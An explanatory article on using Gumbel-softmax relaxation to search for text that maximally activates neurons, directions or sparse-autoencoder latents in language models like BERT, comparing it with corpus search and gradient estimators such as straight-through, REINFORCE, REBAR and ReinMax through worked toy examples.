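# Gumbel-softmax search for the inputs that explain parts of a language model

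## What does it mean to search for the text that excites part of a language model?

A Gumbel-softmax search is a method for finding text that strongly activates a chosen part of a language model. It is used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, where researchers hope to learn what a part responds to by finding the text that activates it most strongly. The standard way of searching a neural network's inputs requires inputs that can change by small amounts, but text is made of separate words. The method is named after the mathematical trick it uses to get around this, which replaces the choice of a single word with a smooth, noisy mixture of words.

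### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. A one-hot vector can represent each token as a list of 30,522 numbers, with a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else.

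A one-hot vector identifies its token and carries no other information. "Cat" sits exactly as far from "kitten" as from "mortgage". The model therefore exchanges it for an embedding, a shorter vector whose values come out of training, 768 of them in BERT's case. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, the paper that brought the Gumbel-softmax trick to this problem, write the exchange as a matrix product:

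E = XM

X has one row for every position in the text and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and each row is a one-hot vector. Each row of M, the embedding matrix, is the embedding of one token. E holds the embeddings of the whole text, in order. For example, a toy vocabulary might have four tokens, *cat*, *dog*, *ran* and *sat*, with the embeddings (2, 1), (3, 1), (0, 4) and (1, 5). The one-hot vector for *dog* is (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying it by M multiplies every row except the one for *dog* by zero, so the result is 0 × (2, 1) + 1 × (3, 1) + 0 × (0, 4) + 0 × (1, 5) = (3, 1), the embedding of *dog*.

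### Units and their activations

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the previous layer's vectors. Each number in these vectors is the activation of one neuron. BERT has 12 layers with 768 outputs each, so counting only these outputs, it has 9,216 neurons at every position in the text.

Combinations of neurons are worth studying as well as single neurons. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) treats the activations of a layer as coordinates in a space. Each neuron is an axis of that space, and any combination of neurons is a direction in it. The activation of a direction is how far the layer's activation vector extends along it. Here, a *unit* means the part of the model under study, whether that is a neuron, a group of neurons or a direction.

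Looking beyond neurons is useful because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe an image classifier neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it has to store them along directions that do not line up with the neurons.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a helper network that rewrites a layer's activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a very large stock. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, give the arithmetic:

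x̂ = W_dec · f(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

The first matrix, W_enc, turns x into a much longer vector, and a function f leaves most of that vector's entries at zero. The second matrix, W_dec, rebuilds an approximation of x from the few that remain. Each entry of the long vector is the activation of one sparse autoencoder latent. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Cardoso and colleagues describe one latent that is active in passages about the Marvel films and another that picks out words like "bit" and "little". Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, consider latents a more precise target than neurons because each latent ideally corresponds to a single concept. But the latents' directions overlap, and Cardoso and colleagues warn that latents can interfere with one another, especially at low activations.

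### Where the idea came from

The search for exciting inputs began with images. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what the units in the upper layers of a network compute, and reasoned that the input to which a unit responds most strongly is a fair first approximation. They named the technique activation maximisation. Later work on vision mostly says feature visualisation, and work on text sometimes says dreaming. In symbols, the task is to find

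x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's activation on image x and ρ fixes the overall size of the image. Without some such limit the problem may have no answer: if a unit simply adds up weighted pixel values, doubling every pixel doubles the activation, and one can go on doubling for ever.

The method is gradient ascent. A gradient lists, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became very slightly brighter. One step of the search nudges all the pixels at once in the direction that helps, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes as

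x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

with f now standing for the activation and η for the size of the step. Training a network uses the same calculus, but training adjusts the network's weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image moves. Erhan and colleagues began with random pixels, took a step, rescaled the image to the average size of a real one, and repeated until the activation stopped rising by much. Their networks had learned from handwritten digits and small patches of natural scenes. For each unit they tried nine random starting images, and most of the nine ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a unit three layers up is a complicated function with, in principle, many separate peaks.

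In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to a large classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised the score of a class minus a penalty on large pixel values, and obtained pictures in which several aspects of the class appear at once. The exact target matters because a search can raise the probability of a class just by making all the other classes less likely, so they maximised the raw score instead.

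Even on images, unconstrained activation maximisation mostly produces noise and fine repetitive texture that no photograph contains but that the neuron still responds to strongly, according to Olah and colleagues. They addressed this by restricting the search, for instance by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that still excited the neuron after these changes could build up. Any method that can invent its own input runs this risk, and there is no reason to expect text to be an exception.

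### Corpus search

Olah and colleagues place the restrictions on a spectrum, from letting the search build any input to letting it choose only among inputs that already exist. For language models, the second extreme is corpus search, which Cardoso and colleagues call the standard approach. Researchers run the model over a large body of real text, record the unit's activation at every token and keep the passages where it was highest. This requires no gradients. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, for example, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) scanned 500 million tokens and kept the top 64 passages for a neuron.

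One advantage of searching a corpus is that people wrote the text, so it is usually readable. A corpus also contains passages that activate the unit moderately or weakly, which help to show the limits of what the unit responds to.

The first objection to searching a corpus is that it leaves out some kinds of text. Poerner and colleagues point out that ordinary text contains few ungrammatical sentences. The passages that most excite a neuron will therefore nearly all be grammatical, whether or not the neuron depends on grammar, and a researcher who reads them may conclude that it has learned syntax. They also imagine a neuron that fires for both food and sport. If the two rarely appear in the same passage, the top results may all concern food, and the researcher would miss the neuron's response to sport.

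Olah and colleagues put the more general worry in terms of causes. Real examples come with everything that tends to accompany the thing the unit responds to, and reading them does not separate the cause from its companions. An input built from scratch has only what raised the activation. (As the noisy images show, this may include things that nobody wanted.)

A corpus search also needs a great deal of text to find rare triggers. Thompson and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia 12B, an open language model, that responds to phrases like "for example" and also to the misspelling "exmaple". The problem also affects less unusual cases. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) covers only latents for which 2 million tokens of text supplied at least 15 activating passages, and which still responded to at least 90% of those passages after shortening. In one family of sparse autoencoders,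 the two conditions together excluded 51% of latents at a dictionary size of about 65,000 and 79% at about a million. The shortening accounts for some of that loss, but a corpus of this size evidently leaves many latents with too few examples to study.

Text found in a corpus can be better evidence than built text. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction, and compared its output with a search of 10 million tokens. For about 30% of 512 sparse autoencoder latents, the best of eight generated texts activated the latent more strongly than anything in the corpus. The corpus did at least as well for the rest. Corpus passages were also more informative. When a second language model wrote a description of each latent from examples,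 descriptions based on corpus passages correctly matched 71% of other passages that activate the latent, compared with 38% for descriptions based on the generated texts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of variety in the generated texts, since they had rewarded their generator for the single most activating text. A gradient search has the same aim, so its results will probably lack variety too.

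### What each method costs

A corpus search takes a lot of computation, but software can record the activations of thousands of units in a single pass, so the computation per unit is small. An input search must be run separately for each unit. Thompson and colleagues report about 200 seconds on one graphics processor for a single run of their method, which edits real tokens step by step, and Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds for the methods they compared. Either time is short for one neuron, but the sparse autoencoders that Cardoso and colleagues used have roughly 16,000 latents per layer. At 80 seconds each, one layer would take one processor about fifteen days.

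For a handful of units, search takes less computation than a pass over a corpus. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that describes latents, and let it gather evidence by placing candidate tokens from the vocabulary into a very short template. For one latent, this and the follow-up tests took 0.59 million token positions, against 4.72 million for a pass over their corpus. If no work could be shared between latents, eight latents would take as many positions as the corpus pass. Liu and colleagues scored each description on whether text that fits it activates the latent and whether near misses leave it inactive. Descriptions that started from short templates did nearly as well as those that started from corpus examples, with final scores of 88.5% and 91.4%.

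Sharing also stops helping when the target is more complex than a list of units. Cardoso and colleagues give circuits and collections of latents as examples of targets for which scanning a corpus takes too much compute.

### Why nobody can try everything

When the input is a single token, trying every token in the vocabulary is guaranteed to find the one that activates a neuron most. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) did this for each of 924 BERT neurons in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. But many units depend on more than one token. Graham and colleagues distinguish latents that respond sharply to a single token from those whose activation spreads over a whole paragraph, such as one that detects French.

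Each further position multiplies the work by 30,522. Two positions allow about 930 million sequences, which a machine testing a million a second would finish in a quarter of an hour. Three would take it most of a year. Five positions give

30,522⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10²²

sequences, and the same machine would need more than 800 million years. A corpus barely touches this space: 500 million tokens of text contain at most 500 million different five-token sequences, or about one in fifty trillion of those possible. The fraction exaggerates what a corpus search misses, since nearly all the other sequences are gibberish. But some of them are the misspellings and odd combinations that a corpus leaves out, and no list says which.

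An image of a few hundred pixels also has far too many possible versions to test, but gradient ascent can still search them because the gradient gives a direction for each step. Part of this method also works for text. In practice, software fetches an embedding by looking up a row of M. This lookup has no derivative, but Cardoso and colleagues note that multiplying a one-hot vector by M gives the same result and does have one. The gradient therefore shows how the activation would change if any entry of X increased slightly.

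Even a small change to X can leave it no longer representing text. Suppose that gradient ascent moves the row for *dog* in the toy vocabulary from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0.6, 0, 0.3). Multiplying by M now gives (2.3, 2.2), a blend of *cat*, *dog* and *sat* that is not the embedding of any token. To get back to text, the search has to pick one token, such as the one with the largest entry, which is still *dog*. If another small change to the row leaves *dog* as the pick, the activation on the real text stays the same, so its gradient is zero. A large enough change switches the pick abruptly to another token, and the gradient is undefined at the switch. The activation's gradient can therefore guide changes to the mixture, but no useful gradient passes through the choice of a token.

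## How does the Gumbel-softmax trick give a choice of word a gradient?

A search cannot change a word by a small amount, but it can change the probability of choosing that word by a small amount. A Gumbel-softmax search therefore holds a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. The search adjusts the scores to raise the average activation over tokens drawn with these probabilities. This average has the same maximum as the activation itself, because it can never exceed the activation on the best token and equals it when that token has all the probability.

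Take three words from the toy vocabulary, *cat*, *dog* and *ran*, with the embeddings (2, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 4), and let their current probabilities be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose that the unit under study simply multiplies the two numbers of an embedding, so that its activation is 2 on *cat*, 3 on *dog* and 0 on *ran*. The average activation is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.1. The derivative of this average with respect to the score of word k is

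p_k × (h_k − 2.1)

where h_k is the activation on word k. This gives −0.06 for *cat*, +0.27 for *dog* and −0.21 for *ran*, so the search should raise the score of *dog* and lower the other two.

Calculating the exact gradient requires the activation for every possible word. For a whole text, this means running the model on every possible text, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* usually takes too much computation. In practice, the gradient has to be estimated from very few runs, and the Gumbel-softmax trick is one way to do this.

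### Choosing a word by adding noise

The trick starts from an older result about random choice, the Gumbel-max trick. For each word, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and convert it into a noise value:

g = −log(−log u)

Logarithms here are natural. We add g to the logarithm of each word's probability and pick the word with the largest total. This picks each word with exactly its own probability. With the draws 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50, the three words come out as follows.

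| Word | p | log p | u | g | log p + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.70 |
| *dog* | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| *ran* | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −1.94 |

*Dog* has the largest total, so this draw selects *dog*, even though *cat* is twice as likely.

To prove the result, one needs the distribution of g. The value −log(−log u) is below some number z exactly when u is below exp(−exp(−z)). Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of this is

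F(z) = exp(−exp(−z))

which is the standard Gumbel distribution. Its derivative, exp(−z) × exp(−exp(−z)), is the density of g at z.

*Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) sets out the rest of the proof as an integral, and the same steps work on the example. Suppose that the noise on *dog* is z. *Cat* loses to *dog* if its own noise is below z + log(0.3/0.6), which has probability exp(−2 exp(−z)). *Ran* loses if its noise is below z + log(0.3/0.1), which has probability exp(−⅓ exp(−z)). Once z is fixed, these two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Multiplying by the density of z as well gives

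exp(−z) × exp(−(1 + 2 + ⅓) exp(−z))

and the chance that *dog* wins is the integral of this over all z. Writing v for exp(−z) turns it into the integral of exp(−(10/3)v) from zero to infinity, which is 3/10, the probability of *dog*. The same thing happens for any word in a vocabulary of any size. The bracket adds up p_i/p_j over all words i, which comes to 1/p_j, and the integral is then p_j.

The noise can also be read as a race between the words, in which word i finishes after a time of −log(u_i)/p_i and the word with the largest total finishes first. In the example, *dog* finishes at 0.74, *cat* at 2.01 and *ran* at 6.93. A word with twice the probability of another takes half as long on average and is twice as likely to win.

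The Gumbel distribution is named after Emil Gumbel, who studied the statistics of extremes, such as the highest flood of a year. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, credit the trick to his 1954 lectures. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, trace it to Duncan Luce's 1959 book on how individuals choose and to a 1977 paper by John Yellott that connected Luce's theory with this distribution. They also explain that the noise has to be of this kind because normally distributed noise would produce random choices too, but with no simple formula for their probabilities. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, survey later uses, which include drawing several samples at once.

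This helps a search because the noise has the same distribution whatever the scores are, and the scores enter only through an addition, which has a derivative. Machine learning researchers call this rewriting reparameterisation. For example, one can write a normal variable as its mean plus its standard deviation times standard normal noise.

Taking the largest total still blocks the gradient, just as picking the largest entry of a mixture does. *Dog* has the largest total by 0.99, so a slight change to any score leaves the chosen embedding at (3, 1).

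### Replacing the choice with a mixture

Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues independently published the same remedy in 2016. Both replaced the choice of the largest total with a softmax over the noisy totals:

y_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/t) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/t)

Here t is the temperature. The values y_i are positive and add up to one, so they describe a mixture of words. Multiplying them by the embedding matrix gives a soft input. Jang and colleagues named the distribution of y the Gumbel-softmax, while Maddison and colleagues named it the Concrete distribution because it is a continuous relaxation of a discrete variable. The same three draws give different mixtures at different temperatures.

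| Temperature | *cat* | *dog* | *ran* | Soft input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | almost 0 | (3.00, 1.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.07 | (2.53, 1.22) | 3.08 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | (1.78, 1.89) | 3.36 |

*Dog* has the largest share at every temperature, because dividing all the totals by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Maddison and colleagues prove that rounding a soft sample to its largest entry gives a correct random draw at any temperature. The soft sample approaches a one-hot vector as t approaches zero and an even mixture of the whole vocabulary as t grows.

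The distribution has an exact density. For n words it is

p(y) = (n − 1)! × tⁿ⁻¹ × (Σ_i p_i / y_iᵗ)⁻ⁿ × Π_i (p_i / y_iᵗ⁺¹)

For example, with two equally likely words and a temperature of t = 1, each word's share of a sample is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. At lower temperatures, the samples cluster near the two pure words, and at higher temperatures they cluster around the half-and-half mixture.

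With noise and a low temperature, nearly every input is close to some real word, even when the probabilities are spread across several words. If the search instead fed the model the plain mixture of 0.6 *cat*, 0.3 *dog* and 0.1 *ran*, without noise, the input would not be close to any single word until one probability was much larger than the others.

How low the temperature t must be depends on the size of the vocabulary. If all of BERT's 30,522 tokens were equally likely, the winning token at t = 1 would typically make up only about a tenth of the mixture, and thousands of others would share the rest.

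### Low temperatures make the gradient noisy

Because the softmax is smooth, the mixture now has a derivative with respect to every score:

∂y_i/∂s_j = (1/t) × y_i × (d_ij − y_j)

where d_ij is 1 if i and j are the same word and 0 otherwise. Raising a word's score increases its own share and takes from the shares of all the others. The factor 1/t appears because the softmax divides the scores by t.

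In the example, the derivative of *dog*'s share with respect to its own score is 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.22, at t = 1. At t = 0.1 it is 10 × 0.99995 × 0.00005, or about 0.0005, some 450 times smaller. *Dog* already has almost the whole mixture, so its share can hardly grow.

The derivative depends heavily on the draw. If the draw for *cat* had been 0.64 instead of 0.30, *cat* and *dog* would have tied. Each would then have half the mixture at t = 0.1, and the derivative would be 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, about 5,000 times the earlier value. At t = 0.01, the derivative at a tie is 25.

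As t approaches zero, the average derivative over many draws approaches 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is how fast the probability of choosing *dog* grows with its score. But at t = 0.01, about 97 draws in 100 give a derivative below 0.1, and fewer than one in 100 gives a derivative above 10. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average would take nearly 8,000 draws.

*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) warns that at low temperatures gradients can vanish and their variance grows. Both happen at once because most draws give almost no gradient and a few near-ties supply nearly all of the average. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017) note in *REBAR* that the variance grows without limit as the temperature goes to zero.

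### High temperatures make it wrong

At a high temperature, the gradient varies much less from draw to draw, but it is the gradient of a different problem, because the model receives mixtures of words instead of single words. A unit may respond to a mixture in a way that it does not respond to any single word. In the toy unit, a blend of two-thirds *dog* and one-third *ran* has the embedding (2, 2) and produces an activation of 4, while the best real word produces 3 and *ran* alone produces 0.

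At t = 10, the example draw gives gradients of about −0.04 for *cat*, +0.03 for *dog* and +0.01 for *ran*, but the exact gradient for *ran* is −0.21. Averaging over more draws would not bring the estimate close to this value, because at this temperature the mixture is nearly even whatever the noise. Statisticians use the term bias for an error that averaging does not remove. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off, with little bias and much variance at low temperatures and the reverse at high ones.

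Tucker and colleagues tested the effect of a biased gradient on a problem with one random value b, which is either 0 or 1. They minimised the average of (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 at 0 and 0.3025 at 1, so the best solution is to choose 0 every time. A value of 0.45 would have no loss, but b cannot take it. Gradient descent with the relaxed gradient settled on a random mixture of 0 and 1, while the unbiased methods found the best solution. Lowering the temperature was enough to fix this small problem.

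Maddison and colleagues showed that if the temperature is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of words, the density has no peak at a mixture of words, whatever their probabilities. The limit is 0.5 for three words and about 0.00003 for BERT's vocabulary. At the latter temperature, practically every draw would give a gradient of zero. They call this rule conservative and say that the best temperature should be found by experiment. They kept the temperature fixed throughout each run. Jang and colleagues lowered it during training in one set of experiments, though never below 0.5, and left it at 1 in another.

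### Giving the model a real word

Mixtures are also a problem because the language model was never trained on them. One way around this is the straight-through estimator, which feeds the model the word that won the draw but computes the gradient as if the input had been the soft sample. In the example, the model receives (3, 1), the embedding of *dog*, while the derivative comes from the mixture with weights 0.25, 0.68 and 0.07. This takes one line of code, which subtracts the soft sample from the one-hot vector, treats the difference as a constant, and adds it to the soft sample.

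The basic idea is older than the Gumbel-softmax, and Liu and colleagues trace it to the perceptron, a simple neural network of the 1950s. The plain straight-through estimator computes its derivative from the probabilities without noise, while the version that Jang and colleagues introduced uses the same noise to choose the word and to compute the derivative.

The search now always uses the activation of a real word, but the gradient is still wrong. Liu and colleagues identified exactly how it is wrong for the plain version at a temperature of 1. Judging whether to replace one word with another requires the difference between their activations. The estimator approximates this difference linearly, by multiplying the slope at the word the model received by the step to the other word.

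The toy unit shows how bad the guess can be. At *dog*, whose embedding is (3, 1), the slope of the activation is 1 along the first number and 3 along the second. Moving to *ran*, whose embedding is (0, 4), changes the first number by −3 and the second by +3. The straight-line guess is therefore that the activation will rise by −3 + 9 = 6, but it falls by 3. Averaged over all three words that might have been drawn, the estimated gradient is −0.46 for *cat*, +0.16 for *dog* and +0.29 for *ran*. A search that followed this gradient would favour *ran*, the only word that does not activate the unit.

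Using the Gumbel noise and a very low temperature would fix this case. Only near-ties then contribute to the gradient, and each of the two tied words wins about half the time, so the average uses the slopes at both ends of the step. This gives the exact difference for the toy unit because its activation is quadratic, but it does not for a general function, and a language model is far from quadratic. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, attributes the bias to the mismatch between the real embedding that enters the model and the soft one that the gradient assumes, and concludes that lowering the temperature does not eliminate it.

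The relaxed version is easier to justify, because its gradient is at least the correct gradient of the problem with mixtures. Maddison and colleagues observe that nobody had shown straight-through gradients to be the gradients of any function. Experimental results are mixed. Jang and colleagues trained networks to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 20 choices with ten options each, and to rebuild the images from it. They scored each network by a bound on how poorly it accounts for the images, so lower is better. The relaxed version scored 101.5, the straight-through version with Gumbel noise 107.8 and the plain straight-through version 110.9. Paulus, Maddison and Krause ran similar tests in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020). The relaxed version was slightly ahead when each choice had two options, with 96.4 against 97.1. With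 sixteen options and their larger batch size, the straight-through version was ahead, with 92.6 against 94.3.

### REINFORCE

There is also a way to get an unbiased gradient without relaxing anything. The score-function estimator, which most researchers call REINFORCE, draws a word, runs the model on it and multiplies the activation by the derivative of the log-probability of that word:

h(word) × ∂ log p(word)/∂s_k

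This derivative is 1 − p_k if the drawn word is k, and −p_k otherwise. The estimator therefore raises the score of the drawn word, in proportion to the activation, and lowers the scores of all the others. The toy example has only three possible outcomes.

| Word drawn | Chance | Change for *cat* | Change for *dog* | Change for *ran* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | 0.6 | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| *dog* | 0.3 | −1.8 | +2.1 | −0.3 |
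| *ran* | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.06 | +0.27 | −0.21 |

The averages match the exact gradient, but no single draw comes close to it, and the estimate points towards *cat* and away from *dog* six times in ten.

Subtracting a typical activation, called a baseline, before multiplying makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. A sampled word's score then rises only if its activation is above the baseline. With a baseline of 2.1 in the example, the variance summed over the three scores falls from about 2.8 to 0.65.

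REINFORCE doesn't use information about how the activation changes inside the model, so it works even when the model has no gradient. But each run yields only one number about one word, whereas a gradient through the model contains an estimate, accurate or not, for every word in the vocabulary. Jang and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the variance of REINFORCE's gradient estimate grows in proportion to the number of options.

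In Paulus and colleagues' tests with sixteen options and small batches, REINFORCE with a simple running baseline scored 169.4, against 96.8 for the relaxed version. REINFORCE does much better with more elaborate baselines. Maddison and colleagues compared their method with VIMCO, a relative of REINFORCE that draws several samples and uses each as a baseline for the others. VIMCO was generally better for networks with linear layers, while the relaxation was generally better for networks with non-linear ones. Language models are non-linear, which favours the relaxation, but the networks tested were tiny by comparison and were trained on a different task.

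### Later estimators

The REBAR estimator of Tucker and colleagues combines both approaches. It takes the REINFORCE estimate and subtracts a similar one computed on a soft sample. Because the soft sample resembles the real draw, the two estimates tend to err in the same direction, and much of the noise cancels. REBAR then adds back the average of what it subtracted, which it can estimate with little noise by using the gradient through the relaxation. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased at any temperature, so the temperature can be tuned during training just to reduce the noise. Each step takes about twice as much computation as with the relaxed version.

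Paulus and colleagues instead reduced the variance of the straight-through gradient. Many noise values pick the same word, and so give the model the same input, but each gives a different derivative. Their Gumbel-Rao estimator keeps the word, repeatedly redraws the noise from the values that pick it, and averages the derivatives. It still needs only one run of the model. The averaging lowers the variance without changing the bias, and they prove that the total error cannot increase.

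Averaging helps most at low temperatures, where the noise is worst. They trained a network to work out nested arithmetic expressions, which it had to parse by making discrete choices. On expressions of up to ten symbols at t = 0.01, the ordinary straight-through version got 38.8% right, and averaging over ten redraws raised this to 66.4%. At t = 1 the two were nearly equal, with 65.8% for the ordinary version and 66.7% with averaging.

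Liu and colleagues designed the ReinMax estimator to reduce the bias. It replaces the slope at one end of a step with the average of the slopes at both ends. For the step from *dog* to *ran*, the slope at *dog* predicts a change of +6 and the slope at *ran* predicts −12. Their average, −3, is exactly right because the toy activation is quadratic. In general, the average is only a closer approximation. ReinMax doesn't need to run the model on both words, because reweighting the slope at the sampled word gives the same result on average.

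ReinMax reduces bias but increases variance. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax in a small image-compression network, compared with 2.7 for the plain straight-through version. They built two variants that use the averaging of Paulus and colleagues, which lowers the variance but reintroduces some bias. With 64 options per choice, the better variant had a training score of 100.2 (lower is better), compared with 101.1 for ReinMax, 103.9 for the straight-through version with Gumbel noise and 114.0 for the plain one. With four options per choice, ReinMax was best. Wang and Bui conclude that low variance matters more as the number of options grows.

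A text search would do well to accept some bias in return for less noise if that pattern held up to a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. It may not, because 64 options are far fewer and these experiments trained the weights of small networks instead of searching the inputs of a large one. Wang and Bui also tried other ways of weighting the two slopes, and none did better than a plain average. They argue that when only the slopes at the two ends are available, the plain average is in some sense the best approximation possible with a practical amount of computation.

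*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) changes the source of the noise by reparameterising the choice with a diffusion process, which turns noise into a sample in many small steps.

### Noise as a penalty on curvature

Two recent papers look at the noise as something useful in its own right. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked what adding Gumbel noise does to the quantity that training minimises, the loss. If the noise is small, one can expand the loss around its value without noise. The noise shifts every score by the same amount on average, which a softmax ignores, so the first-order effect disappears. What remains is half the variance of the noise times the curvature of the loss. A standard Gumbel variable has variance π²/6, and dividing the noise by t divides its variance by t², so that

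average loss ≈ loss without noise + (π²/12t²) × total curvature

The total curvature is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to the scores divided by t. Minimising the average loss therefore penalises places where the loss curves sharply upwards and favours broad, flat minima. This could help when a mixture is rounded to a single option, because rounding raises the loss less in a flat region.

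Yousefi and colleagues tested this on networks in which each node must end up as one of 16 logic gates, such as AND or OR. Without noise, these networks train on mixtures of gates and lose accuracy when each mixture is replaced with a single gate. Adding Gumbel noise and the straight-through estimator reduced this drop in accuracy by 98% and made training 4.5 times faster. Noise alone reduced the drop, and adding the straight-through estimator reduced it further but slowed training somewhat. Intermediate temperatures worked best. At t = 0.25, training took about 440,000 steps to come within one percentage point of its best accuracy, compared with more than 900,000 at both 0.01 and 1.

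The formula is weaker support for low temperatures than Yousefi and colleagues suggest. They conclude from it that a temperature of 0.1 gives strong smoothing, since the factor 1/t² is then 100. But the expansion holds only when the noise divided by t is small, and at t = 0.1 that ratio has a standard deviation of about 13. The terms the formula omits grow even faster as t falls. They have better evidence from the trained networks, where the estimated curvature did decrease with the temperature.

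Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, derive a similar penalty for language models. They train a model to reason in mixtures of token embeddings instead of written words, and add Gumbel noise at t = 1 to the mixtures the model learns to produce. Their proof also assumes that the noise is small. This is doubtful even at t = 1, where a typical draw can change the ratio between two tokens' shares by a factor of six.

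In a search for high activations, the sign is reversed, so the noise would penalize narrow peaks. The search would favor a mixture that still excites a unit when its proportions vary somewhat over one that does so only at very exact proportions. Neither group tested this on a search over inputs.

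## How is the trick used to search a model's inputs?

Gradient ascent works by adjusting numbers, and a text can be represented as numbers in more than one way. Poerner and colleagues compared four ways on a small network trained on image captions. Only the Gumbel-softmax version found text that activated the network's neurons more than the text found by searching a corpus.

### Four ways to make text adjustable

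The simplest way to search a model's inputs is to change the embeddings directly, as if they were the pixels of an image. At the end of the search, each position gets the word with the nearest embedding. But nothing keeps the vectors near any word while the search runs. Poerner and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, to measure how far the vectors strayed. The average similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest real word was only 0.24. For comparison, if 10,000 words pointed in random directions in the same 1,024-dimensional space, a typical vector would have a similarity of about 0.12 to the nearest one. Swapping an optimised vector for its nearest word therefore changes the input a great deal, and the word may not activate the neuron.

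Alternatively, the search can keep the embedding matrix M fixed and adjust the entries of X in the product E = XM. Without limits, these entries can become very large or negative. In the toy vocabulary of *cat*, *dog*, *ran* and *sat*, a row with 10 for *cat* and −5 for *dog* gives the embedding (5, 5). Picking the largest entry turns the row into *cat*, whose embedding is (2, 1). Adjusting X also barely restricts the search. BERT has about 40 times as many tokens as numbers in an embedding, so some combination of positive and negative weights can almost certainly produce any embedding.

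Passing each row of X through a softmax keeps the weights from being negative and makes them add up to one, so the input is always a weighted average of real embeddings. Poerner and colleagues point out that the best average may still spread over many words, making it unlike anything the network received in training. Their fourth version treats the softmax weights as probabilities and draws a Gumbel-softmax sample from them.

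The softmax alone may achieve very little. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, recovering an unknown text from a language model's output. They tested random sequences of one to ten tokens. Searching over embeddings directly recovered 24.6% of them exactly, and searching over softmax weights recovered 23.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Their full method, which also uses softmax weights without noise, recovered 79.5%, but the improvement came from three other changes: shrinking the scores towards zero at every step, resetting the optimiser's running averages every 50 steps, and leaving out a correction that the optimiser normally applies.

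Direct embedding search did reasonably well on this problem, probably because a real text had produced the target output, so at least one of the best inputs was a real text. In a search for the highest activation, the best input may not be a real text.

### A mixture that no word can match

Suppose a new vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.3), and a unit's activation is f = 4xy, where x and y are the two numbers of the embedding.

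| Input | Embedding | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.72 |
| Half A, half B | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

C is the best real token, but an even mixture of A and B scores higher, even though neither activates the unit alone.

At that mixture, the slope of the activation is 2 along each of the two numbers. The gradient is therefore 2 for the weights of A and B, and 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.8 for the weight of C. Because softmax weights add up to one, C can gain weight only by taking it from A and B, which would lower the activation. A softmax search therefore lowers C's weight. This happens from the first step even if all three tokens start with equal weight, since the gradients there are 1.73 for A, 2.13 for B and 1.68 for C. The search ends at half A and half B, and rounding this to a real token gives an activation of zero.

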